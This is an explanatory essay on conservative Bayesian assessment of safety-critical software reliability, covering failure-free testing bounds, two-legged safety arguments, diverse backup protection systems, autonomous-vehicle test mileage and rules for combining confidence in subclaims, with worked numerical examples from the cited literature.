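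This gives p₀ a large effect on the result, so there is a temptation to overstate p₀. It is also hard to check, because a clean record isn't enough to distinguish a perfect system from one with a pfd of one in a billion. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose using confidence in the absence of faults in this way to estimate how likely a system is to run for a long time without a critical failure.

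### The worst case depends on the question

In the 50-demand example, 0.02 is the most damaging pfd only when the measure is the probability that the next demand will fail. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one measure will generally not be the worst case for another.

The table gives answers to three questions for the same assessor, who has 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0005 and has seen 50 demands without a failure. The last column shows the answers from an assessor who finds the prior that is worst for the next demand and uses it for all three questions.

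| Question | Most damaging pfd | Correct worst-case answer | Answer using the next-demand prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the next demand to fail? | about 0.02 | 0.000573 | 0.000573 |
| How much doubt is there that the pfd is at most 0.001? | just above 0.001 | 0.98% | 0.38% |
| How likely is at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands? | about 0.0035 | 39.9% | 39.6% |

Doubt about a claimed pfd of 0.001 stays highest when the bad system's pfd is just above 0.001, because the test is then least likely to expose it. Assuming a pfd of 0.02 instead understates the doubt by a factor of 2.6, although the two values happen to give similar probabilities of failure over the next 1,000 demands.

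Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that borrowing a "conservative" assumption from a different calculation can only err by making the system look too good. The worst-case prior for a calculation gives the least favourable answer, so any other prior gives an answer that is the same or more favourable. Assessors who borrow the assumption therefore lose the protection they wanted from it.

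A shortcut for long runs errs on the safe side. An assessor could treat 0.000573 as the known pfd and calculate the chance of surviving 1,000 demands as (1 − 0.000573)^1000, which is 56%. Bishop and colleagues call this incorrect, and the true worst case is 60%, but the shortcut can only be too pessimistic. When the pfd is uncertain, the possibility that it is below average raises the chance of surviving a long run by more than the possibility that it is above average lowers it, so the chance is at least as high as it would be with the average pfd.

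### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers have since turned the approach into a general method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the pfd is below 0.0001". Many priors fit those beliefs. In principle, the assessor updates every one of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer, but in practice theorems identify the worst prior directly.

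One version requires only the assessor's probability that the system is fault-free, not an estimate of how unreliable the system is if it does have faults. This result comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) and is described by Salako and Muhammad (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the assessor is 90% confident that the system is fault-free, the formula gives these lower limits on the chance of avoiding failure.

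| Clean demands so far | Future demands | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | at least 90% |
| 1,000 | 100 | at least 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | at least 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | at least 92.7% |

The chance that a system will fail in a future run depends on how long that run is compared with the past one. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one will probably survive a short run. Even an assessor who gives the system only a 50% chance of being fault-free can be at least 83% sure that it will survive as many further demands as it has already handled without failing.

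This suggests that when some doubt about a new system is unavoidable, engineers can use it a little at first and extend its use as its record of failure-free operation grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed the idea for autonomous vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), their method links each stage of deployment to a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure in the next period. The risk in the first stage depends entirely on the prior belief, since there is no record yet.

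A single failure invalidates this argument, because it proves that the system has a fault and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be. The lower limit on the chance of surviving future demands drops to zero, even if the system had handled a million demands before the failure. Salako and Muhammad answer the objection that this is absurdly cautious by arguing that the method can only be as optimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs allow. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor needs a reason, stated beforehand, to believe that a faulty system would probably still be very reliable.

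### Counting miles

Autonomous vehicles have accidents, and their makers need to show that these are extremely rare. A widely cited study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers, who have about 1.1 fatal events per 100 million miles. RAND used classical statistics, which don't account for what engineers knew beforehand.

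Zhao and colleagues allow for some of that knowledge. Suppose the makers aimed for a vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor has some confidence before road testing that they succeeded. The number of test miles needed depends heavily on how confident the assessor is.

| Confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
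| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The 50% figure from their formula is almost the same as RAND's. An assessor with better than even odds needs less driving than RAND calculated, even while always assuming the worst about everything left unstated. So a conservative method doesn't necessarily require more evidence than an ordinary one.

But the 90% saves over 200 million miles of testing, so somebody has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many similar systems turned out to be sound after passing the same kind of verification. They think the best prospect is a simple safety monitor, separate from the machine learning, that can stop the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor who is overconfident in the monitor will stop testing too soon, and the method does not protect against that.

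Fatalities quickly increase the mileage needed to support a claim. After one fatality, an assessor with the 90% belief would need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 fatal events per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor with a uniform prior. The conservative method requires more miles here because the uniform prior contains detailed opinions about the failure rate that nobody has justified.

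### When the vehicle changes

Software rarely stays the same for 69 million miles, so Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle that has driven that far and then gets new software or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, the vehicle needs no more driving. It needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and 170 million more if the assessor is 80% confident.

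That last figure is higher than the 69 million an assessor would need when starting from nothing with the 90% belief about a vehicle, because the assessor claims to know different things in the two cities. In the first city, the assessor had a 90% belief that the vehicle was 100 times safer than a human driver. In the second, the assessor has only an 80% belief that it is no worse than before, and if that is false, the worst case puts it just beyond the acceptable rate.

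More driving in the first city can increase the number of miles needed in the new one. A very long clean record could mean that the vehicle is exceptionally safe or that the first city is much less hazardous than the next, and the worst case eventually rests on the second explanation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites later research that adds a belief in fault-freeness, which lets earlier driving support a claim about a changed vehicle even when there is little new data.

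### The price of saying less

Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for the chance of surviving any number of future demands, whether or not the test included failures. Assessors can divide the possible pfds into as many ranges as they like and give a probability for each. The more ranges they use, the closer the answer comes to an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

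The difference can be large when an assessor gives probabilities for only a few ranges. An assessor with the complete uniform prior needs 4,602 clean demands to be about 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. Suppose a second assessor agrees with that prior but will commit only to the probabilities it gives to three ranges of pfd: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The second assessor needs 46,861 clean demands, about ten times as many. If one demand fails during the test, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

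Neither assessor is wrong. The first needs about 42,000 fewer test demands than the second, but relies on the exact shape of a curve chosen largely for convenience, which the second refuses to do. An assessor who could justify even one or two more probabilities might need far fewer tests.

All these figures assume that demands are independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Salako and Muhammad note that there are often good reasons to expect failures to cluster, and that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Salako and Zhao found this when they used the conservative method with a model that allows for such departures. A worst-case prior protects the assessor against unjustified opinions about the pfd, but not against a wrong model of the test.

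## Can a second argument or a backup system lower the bound?

However long the reactor engineers test their software, the bound on their doubt about the claim stays above their doubt about the assumptions. They can get below that limit with a second argument that supports the same claim from different assumptions. Safety engineers call each argument a leg. The reactor engineers can also install a second protection system, which makes failure less likely.

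Bloomfield and Littlewood describe several kinds of two-legged argument. A British defence standard suggested one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistics. A British air traffic standard paired a potentially complex leg with a deliberately simple one. Sometimes both legs use the same evidence, and only the analysts differ.

### Two proofs of the same claim

The arithmetic is simplest when each leg works like a proof, so that the claim is certain if that leg's assumptions are true. Suppose the claim is that a small program has no faults. One leg is a formal verification, which assumes that the specification is right. The other is a check of every input, which assumes that the list of inputs is complete. If either assumption is true, so is the claim, and the claim can be false only if both assumptions are false. The engineers don't know how likely it is to be false in that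 case, so they set the probability to 1, as they did with a single leg:

P(not G given E₁, E₂) ≤ P(not A₁ and not A₂ given E₁, E₂)

If their doubt is 1% for the specification and 5% for the list, then among 10,000 projects like theirs, 100 have a wrong specification and 500 have an incomplete list. If the two problems are independent, five projects have both, and the bound is 0.05%. If every project with a wrong specification also has an incomplete list, 100 projects have both, and the bound is 1%, the same as the verification alone would have given.

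The benefit therefore depends on how likely the list is to be incomplete if the specification is wrong. The second leg divides the doubt by twenty if that chance is 5%, but only halves it if the chance is 50%.

Engineers who know nothing about how often the assumptions of two argument legs fail together can't claim any benefit from the second leg, because in the worst case its assumptions fail whenever those of the first do. To claim a benefit, they have to argue that the two sets of assumptions seldom fail together.

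### A proof and a test

Bloomfield and Littlewood's main example combines a proof that the software has no faults with a test showing that its pfd is below one in a thousand. Software without faults meets that target, so both legs support the claim about the pfd.

If the specification is right, the claim is true. If the specification is wrong but the test's assumptions are true, the doubt is α, the doubt left by a clean test. If both are wrong, the engineers suppose that the claim is false. The bound is then:

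α × P(test assumptions true, specification wrong) + P(both wrong)

Bloomfield and Littlewood set α and the doubt about each argument's assumptions at 10%. The test alone then gives 81% confidence, and the proof alone 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent.

The reactor engineers' test gave a bound of 5.95%, based on an α of 1% and a 5% doubt about the test's assumptions. If they also have a proof, with a 3% doubt about the specification, the combined bound depends on how much the two doubts overlap.

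| How the assumptions are related | Chance that both are wrong | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Never both wrong | 0% | 0.03% |
| Independent | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Test assumptions wrong in half the cases where the specification is wrong | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Test assumptions wrong whenever the specification is wrong | 3% | 3% |

Unlike the bound for two proofs, this bound assumes that α is the same whether or not the specification is wrong. But a wrong specification is a bad sign for software built from it. The engineers should therefore calculate α for software built to a wrong specification. With that α, more than 1% doubt may remain after the same 4,603 demands.

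If α and the doubt about each test's assumptions are all 10%, adding a second test also raises confidence, from 81% to 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent and to 85.5% if both sets are wrong in 5% of cases. Bloomfield and Littlewood give no extra credit when both tests are sound, so with α at 10% a second test cannot raise confidence above 90%.

### Why assumptions fail together

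The simplest reason for both legs to fail together is a shared document. Suppose the specification omits the requirement that the reactor shut down within two seconds. The proof would still show that the software meets the specification, and if the testers wrote their oracle from the same specification, it would accept late shutdowns.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also point to shared misunderstanding. Engineers who learned that their test demands were unrealistic might conclude that they don't understand the plant very well, and they should then doubt their specification too. Using different analysts protects somewhat against individual slips, but people with the same training can make the same mistake.

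Evidence from one leg can also affect the other. A single failure in testing proves that the software has a fault, which refutes the proof leg and leaves the engineers with only the test. They might still have enough failure-free demands to support the pfd statistically, but Littlewood and Wright say that the British nuclear industry would not accept any failure in testing.

Engineers can try to choose assumptions that fail in different circumstances, for example by having people who have never seen the specification write the oracle from the physics of the plant. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this might work better for arguments than for software, because engineers may understand the weaknesses of their arguments better than those of their programs. But they think the new assumptions would probably be weaker and need more evidence to support the same claim.

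### Both legs in one model

Littlewood and Wright's 2007 network combines a testing leg and a verification leg in a single calculation. It has six variables: the pfd, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the verification result, the test result, and whether the assessor accepts the claim. A wrong specification makes bad software more likely and can make a faulty oracle more likely. The verification result depends on the software and the specification, and the test result depends on the software and the oracle. As a worst case, every program passes verification if the specification is wrong and passes the test if the oracle is faulty.

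This model describes an expert's beliefs with twelve numbers, and the remaining doubt can depend heavily on how likely a wrong specification and a faulty oracle are to occur together. In one example, the expert is 80% sure that the specification is correct, and the software then passes both verification and 4,602 test demands. If the oracle is always sound when the specification is wrong, the doubt about a pfd of one in a thousand is 0.02%. If the oracle is always faulty when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

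In another set of examples, errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together, as Littlewood and Wright expect. The expert is equally confident in the specification and the oracle.

| Confidence in each | Chance that both are wrong | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
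| 40% | 42% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

Adding verification to the test helps only slightly in every row. In the top row, the chance of both being wrong would be 4% instead of 10% if the two were independent.

Littlewood and Wright's summary is more encouraging, citing a "reasonably plausible" example in which a second leg cuts doubt to about a third. An expert who is 65% confident in the specification and 50% confident in the oracle is left with 12% doubt from either leg alone and 4.5% from both together.

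That example depends on the two errors occurring together less often than they would if they were independent. The expert gives a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, compared with 17.5% under independence. The paper gives the covariance, a measure of how much the errors tend to occur together, as 0.075, but the probabilities it lists give −0.075. With a covariance of positive 0.075, the same formulas give a doubt of about 9% after both legs, compared with 12% after verification alone and 13% after testing alone. The second leg then removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two thirds.

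Multiplying the doubts from the two legs would give a far too optimistic result, even in the favourable version. Two doubts of 12% multiply to 1.4%, less than a third of the correct 4.5%. The expert began about 80% confident in the claim, and both 12% figures already include that confidence, so multiplying them counts it twice.

### When a second leg lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which each leg raises confidence on its own, but adding the verification to the test lowers it.

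| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean demands | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This expert expected fewer than 1% of programs to pass verification against a correct specification, so success is again a reason to suspect the specification. The expert also believed that a wrong specification almost always comes with a faulty oracle. After the clean test, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.04%, and the successful verification raises it to 3.7%. If both are wrong, the 10,006 clean demands are no evidence about the software.

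As with one leg, the bound must be calculated from the updated doubt. The updated figure of 3.7% gives a valid limit, but the expert's original 0.03% chance that both legs were wrong would give a limit a hundred times lower than the actual doubt of 3.3%.

A second leg can also be harmless but nearly useless. In another case, a successful verification gives 67.018% confidence, and a further 19,921 clean demands raise it to only 67.025%. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, and the test can't reduce that doubt because a faulty oracle passes everything.

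Littlewood and Wright could not find a case in which a helpful test lowered confidence after a helpful verification, and they suspect that this cannot happen in their model. They can prove that it never happens if the claim is that the software never fails, since such software always passes the test.

Few experts would be 99.97% sure of a specification yet expect almost every program to fail verification against it. Still, before paying for a second leg, engineers can usefully ask how likely it would be to succeed if nothing were wrong. If success would be unlikely even then, achieving it should make them check their assumptions.

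### Why two failure probabilities can't be multiplied

If either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor, the reactor is unprotected only when both fail on the same demand. The pair is therefore at least as reliable as the better of the two, a guarantee that adding a second argument cannot provide.

Engineers can multiply the pfds of two systems to find how often both would fail together only if the failures are independent, and experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers can't assume this. If the failures were independent, two systems that each have a pfd of 0.001 would fail together once in a million demands.

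Some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that each system fails on 10% of the difficult demands and never on the rest. Each system then has a pfd of 0.001. Even if the two systems fail independently on difficult demands, both fail on 1% of them. The chance that both fail on a random demand is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is a hundred times the product of their pfds. When the main system fails, the demand must be difficult, so the backup is more likely to fail too.

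To correct the product, the engineers would have to add the covariance of the two systems' difficulty, which measures how much demands that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. They rarely have a way to estimate this covariance.

### A backup that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by replacing the backup's pfd with the probability that the backup has any fault that could make it fail when needed. The idea came from Sizewell B, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that that system was free of faults, but someone might make that claim about the simpler hardware backup.

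There are four possible cases on any demand, because the main system either works or fails and the backup either has a fault or doesn't. The reactor is safe if the main system works or the backup has no faults. That leaves the case in which the main system fails and the backup is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby then suppose that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does, which gives:

P(both fail) ≤ pfd of the main system × P(backup is faulty)

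If the main system has a pfd of 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is faulty, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Engineers testing the complete system would need about 460,000 demands without a failure to show the same figure with 99% confidence.

This multiplication is justified because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One urn contains every demand the reactor might face, with black balls for those on which the main system fails. The other contains every program the backup's developers might have written, with black balls for the faulty ones. Drawing a program from one urn doesn't affect which demand comes out of the other. If the second urn instead held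 demands, with black balls for those on which the backup fails, both draws would have to produce the same demand, so they wouldn't be independent.

Setting the probability that a faulty backup fails on the demands that the main system fails on to 1 makes a useful result possible. The engineers would otherwise have to estimate this probability, which depends on how difficult those demands are for both systems. The bound may still be much too high. If a faulty backup would fail on only one in ten of those demands, the actual probability of failure is one in a million. But even with the pessimistic assumption, the backup lowers the probability of failure a hundredfold.

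"No faults" has to mean that the backup will never fail to do what safety requires. A correct proof that the program meets its specification isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a proof as evidence that the backup is fault-free, to be weighed alongside other evidence such as a simple design and a clean test record. They suggest it would be credible to put the probability that a well-verified backup is faulty between 0.0001 and 0.01, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

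### When both numbers are uncertain

The calculation so far treats the main system's pfd and the chance of a faulty backup as known. An assessor is uncertain about both, and errors in the two estimates may be correlated.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the project went well and a 10% chance that it went badly. If it went well, the main system's pfd is 0.0005 and the chance that the backup is faulty is 0.005. If it went badly, both figures are eleven times as high. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00001. But the average of the products is 0.9 × 0.0000025 + 0.1 × 0.0003025, or about 0.000033, which is more than three times as high.

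Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that something is wrong with both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. In that case, they suppose that the main system always fails and that the backup is certainly faulty and always fails with it. If C covers every reason for the two beliefs to go together, the assessor can multiply the remaining averages, P_A for the main system's pfd and P_B for the chance of a faulty backup:

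P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible value for C, based on a British nuclear guideline that limits how small a probability assessors should claim for causes common to several systems. With 0.001 and 0.01 for the other two numbers, the bound is about 0.00002, and half of that comes from C. Improving the systems further helps very little. If both numbers fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over 0.00001.

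In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London had the kind of problem that C is meant to cover. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel had been judged the healthier of two, but it couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The same wrong assumption about what counted as a healthy computer had disabled both the control system and the independent warning.

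I find C the hardest part of the method to accept. The assessor treats a serious flaw shared by the two systems as certain failure, so setting C to 0.00001 means being 99.999% confident that they share none. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that experts would ever express that much confidence. An assessor with a 1% doubt about the safety requirements would get a bound of 0.01001 with the backup and 0.01099 without it, so the backup would barely lower the bound.

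The assessor could argue that a shared flaw would defeat both systems on only one demand in a thousand. A 1% doubt would then contribute only 0.00001 to the bound. But the one-in-a-thousand figure would need evidence, and the worst-case assumption was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

Researchers also disagree about whether C covers every connection between the two beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby argue that difficult demands should not link them, because a failure on one demand is so different from the presence of a fault anywhere in a program. They think failures of the main system should lower confidence in the backup only if they raise doubts about something the two share, such as the requirements. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues are less optimistic in their 2017 paper. They say that an assessor who sees the main system fail may suspect that the whole problem is difficult, and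 so become less confident in the backup as well.

*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a method that avoids judging the connection. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main system's pfd is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that the chance of a faulty backup is below 0.0001. If both statements are true, the pfd of the pair is below one in 100 million. The chance that at least one is false is at most 15% (5% + 10%), so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in that figure.

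This again adds the doubts together, and it holds however the two beliefs are related. But the result is a confidence statement, not a single probability of failure for the plant's risk calculation. If the assessor counted the 15% doubt as certain failure, the backup would look useless.

### Almost perfect backups

Evidence that a backup has no faults at all is difficult to get from testing, since a very small pfd would explain a clean record just as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace "fault-free" with "quasi-perfect", which means having a pfd below some tiny limit ε (epsilon). Their bound adds a term for the failures that a quasi-perfect backup may still have:

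P(both fail) ≤ ε × P(backup is quasi-perfect) + pfd of the main system × P(backup is not quasi-perfect)

They give the example of a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years. An ε of 0.0001 would give a 99% chance of no failures in those 100 demands, so the backup would probably behave like a perfect one for the life of the plant. But with a pfd of 0.001 for the main system and a 1% chance that the backup isn't quasi-perfect, the bound is 0.000109, about eleven times higher than if the claim were that the backup is "fault-free". An ε of one in a million would lower it to 0.000011. The weaker condition is easier to support, but the engineers have to choose an ε well below the figure they want for the whole system.

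### False alarms

Adding a backup that can shut down a reactor makes a missed shutdown less likely, but the backup can also shut the reactor down unnecessarily. For a reactor, an unnecessary shutdown may mainly cost money, but in other systems a false alarm can be dangerous.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The monitor behaved as specified, so a proof that it was fault-free would not have helped.

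They therefore want engineers to assess false alarms separately, estimating the probability of a fault that could cause one and the consequences if it happens. Where a false alarm would be serious, they suggest that the probability of such a fault may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

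## What can be used instead of the worst case?

The most direct alternative is to estimate the probability that the claim is false if an assumption fails, which the bound sets to 1. For very rare catastrophes, the assessor has to estimate this probability because the worst case gives absurd answers.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument may be flawed, so one in a billion is only the probability given that the argument is sound. To apply the law of total probability, we again need two more numbers: the chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability of the catastrophe if it is.

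If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would make the catastrophe certain, the total probability is about one in a thousand, a million times the report's figure. Almost no activity would pass such a test, since few arguments deserve more than 99.9% confidence. Ord and colleagues instead assume that the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a thousand if the argument were flawed, which makes the total just over one in a million.

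Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Some people feared that its collisions might threaten humanity. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a debate in which several people called such a disaster almost impossible because cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40.

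If such an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the total risk is one in a billion. It would still be one in a billion if the physicists had calculated 10^−20 instead of 10^−40, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. In the journal version of their paper (2010), Ord and colleagues conclude that the collider's risks are larger than the official estimates.

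When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, nearly every other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported. The correction also matters only when the stakes are enormous. An extra one in a million chance deserves attention if it is a chance of a billion deaths, but not if it is a chance of a house fire.

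### How often are arguments wrong?

There is some evidence for the first number, the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research on a large medical database in which journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

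Ord and colleagues also look at errors in simple calculations that people try hard to get right. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt they do so by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, an analysis with 20 such calculations would have about a 2% chance of containing a mistake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

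Arithmetic is only one thing that can go wrong. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

For an asteroid, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and a decision about which planets to leave out. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory can be adequate although it is strictly false. Requiring only adequacy avoids treating a claim as false because of an assumption that is almost certainly false but hardly matters.

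The error rates are more useful as a warning against claiming 99.999% confidence in an argument than as estimates of P(not A), because a rounding error in a medical paper rarely reverses its conclusion. They also give no information about the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues say is generally even harder to evaluate than P(not A).

### Where the second number comes from

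The nuclear industry has its own version of this calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby take it from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018) and call the method "chain of confidence" reasoning:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_notok

P_ok is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_notok is the risk without the argument. Suppose the reactor engineers are 95% confident in an argument that gives a pfd of 0.001.

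| pfd if the argument is wrong | Overall probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.0060 |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 |

The first row is the worst case. Its result is 35 times the result in the last row, so the engineers have to say where their figure came from.

If an argument's assumptions fail, an assessor can go back to what they believed about the claim before they saw the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies this to Bob's lottery ticket. The usual calculation of his chances could be wrong, perhaps because someone has rigged the draw. But there is no more reason to suspect rigging in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so his chance of winning stays the same.

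This is easy for lottery tickets because they are interchangeable. Reactor software isn't, so the engineers would need a record of how similar systems performed. The estimate if the argument is wrong may also differ from the estimate without the argument, because a team whose safety argument contains a serious mistake may also have written worse software than average. The better comparison is with systems whose safety arguments later turned out to be wrong, and there must be far fewer of those.

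The engineers can also work backwards from the probability of failure the plant can tolerate. If that is 0.002, R_notok could be as high as 0.021. They then only need to show that the software would fail less than once in 48 demands even if their main argument were wrong. This is easier to defend than an exact estimate, and a short test with a separate oracle might be enough to support it.

### Modelling what happens when the oracle is wrong

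A Bayesian network builds the missing number out of smaller ones. The assessor lists the uncertain facts, draws an arrow wherever one affects another, and gives a probability for each combination. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt Littlewood and Wright's network into a simpler example in which software is either correct or incorrect. They chose all the values for illustration:

- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
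- The software is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if not.
- The specification is testable with probability 95% if it is correct, and 20% if not. "Testable" means that tests derived from it are likely to show whether it is right.
- With a correct specification, the oracle is correct with probability 99% if the specification is testable and 70% if it isn't. With an incorrect specification, the figures are 2% and 1%.
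- With a correct oracle, correct software always passes and incorrect software passes 5% of the time. With a faulty oracle, the figures are 50% and 30%.

They then ask what can be learned from the test result, first for any specification and then for software whose specification has already been found testable. Their published figures don't match the last value in the list. Their figures would require incorrect software to pass a faulty oracle 85.7% of the time. The table gives both versions.

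| | Published, any specification | Published, testable only | With 30%, any specification | With 30%, testable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% | 13.70% | 7.58% |
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Software is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% | 99.79% | 99.91% |
| Software is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% | 52.96% | 34.86% |

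In both versions the test is weak evidence of whether the software is correct, and its main weakness is the oracle. Before the test the assessor is 98.5% confident in the software, so a pass adds little more than one percentage point. Software that fails the test is still more likely than not to be correct, unless the engineers have checked the specification first.

The network also gives the probability that software is incorrect when it has passed a faulty oracle. With the 30% figure, this probability is 9.7%, whereas the conservative bound would use 100%. The actual doubt after a pass is 0.21%, and the bound is 1.70%, eight times as high.

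Changing the 30% to 85.7% more than doubles the actual doubt, to 0.51%, but raises the bound only to 1.99%. The network's answer is sharper than the bound but more sensitive to its inputs. The network needs 13 probabilities, and one wrong table entry can change the result substantially without anyone noticing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the relationships between the results matter more than the results themselves. They recommend networks only for the parts of an argument where the premises depend on one another in complicated ways. Software can't draw such a network automatically from a safety case, because the safety case doesn't record those dependencies.

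### Different rules for different arguments

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed simpler rules for the rest of an argument. Their method starts from the reason an argument step has several subclaims, whereas the sum of doubts and the product rule treat all premises alike.

One alternative is to picture all the ways the main claim could be false as points in a rectangle. Each subclaim rules out some of those points, and the assessor's confidence depends on how much of the rectangle the subclaims rule out together.

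Two subclaims are diverse if they eliminate doubts by different means. For example, testing and static analysis can both support a claim that software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. If testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, static analysis gives 90%, and the two methods miss such code independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%.

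Sometimes one subclaim eliminates everything that another does, and more. The narrower one then adds nothing, so the assessor uses the higher of the two confidences.

A partitioned argument divides the doubts into separate groups, for example by hazard. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else, including the two hazards together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.

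Finally, sequential subclaims build on each other, and the assessor uses the chain rule, as in Barrett and colleagues' example.

The next table applies all the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. For the sequence, the second and third confidences become 89% and 95%, because each step is more likely to succeed once the earlier steps have succeeded.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
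|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product of confidences | 61.2% |
| Sequential | Chain rule | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, equal weights | Average | 85% |
| Partitioned, weights of 50%, 20% and 30% | Weighted average | 86% |
| Contained | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Diverse and independent | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby print 86.5% for the weighted average, but the expression beside it comes to 86%.

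The same three subclaims can give a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7% depending on the rule used to combine them, so the choice of rule can matter far more than the confidence estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules when the relationship is unclear and investigating further if the answers differ much.

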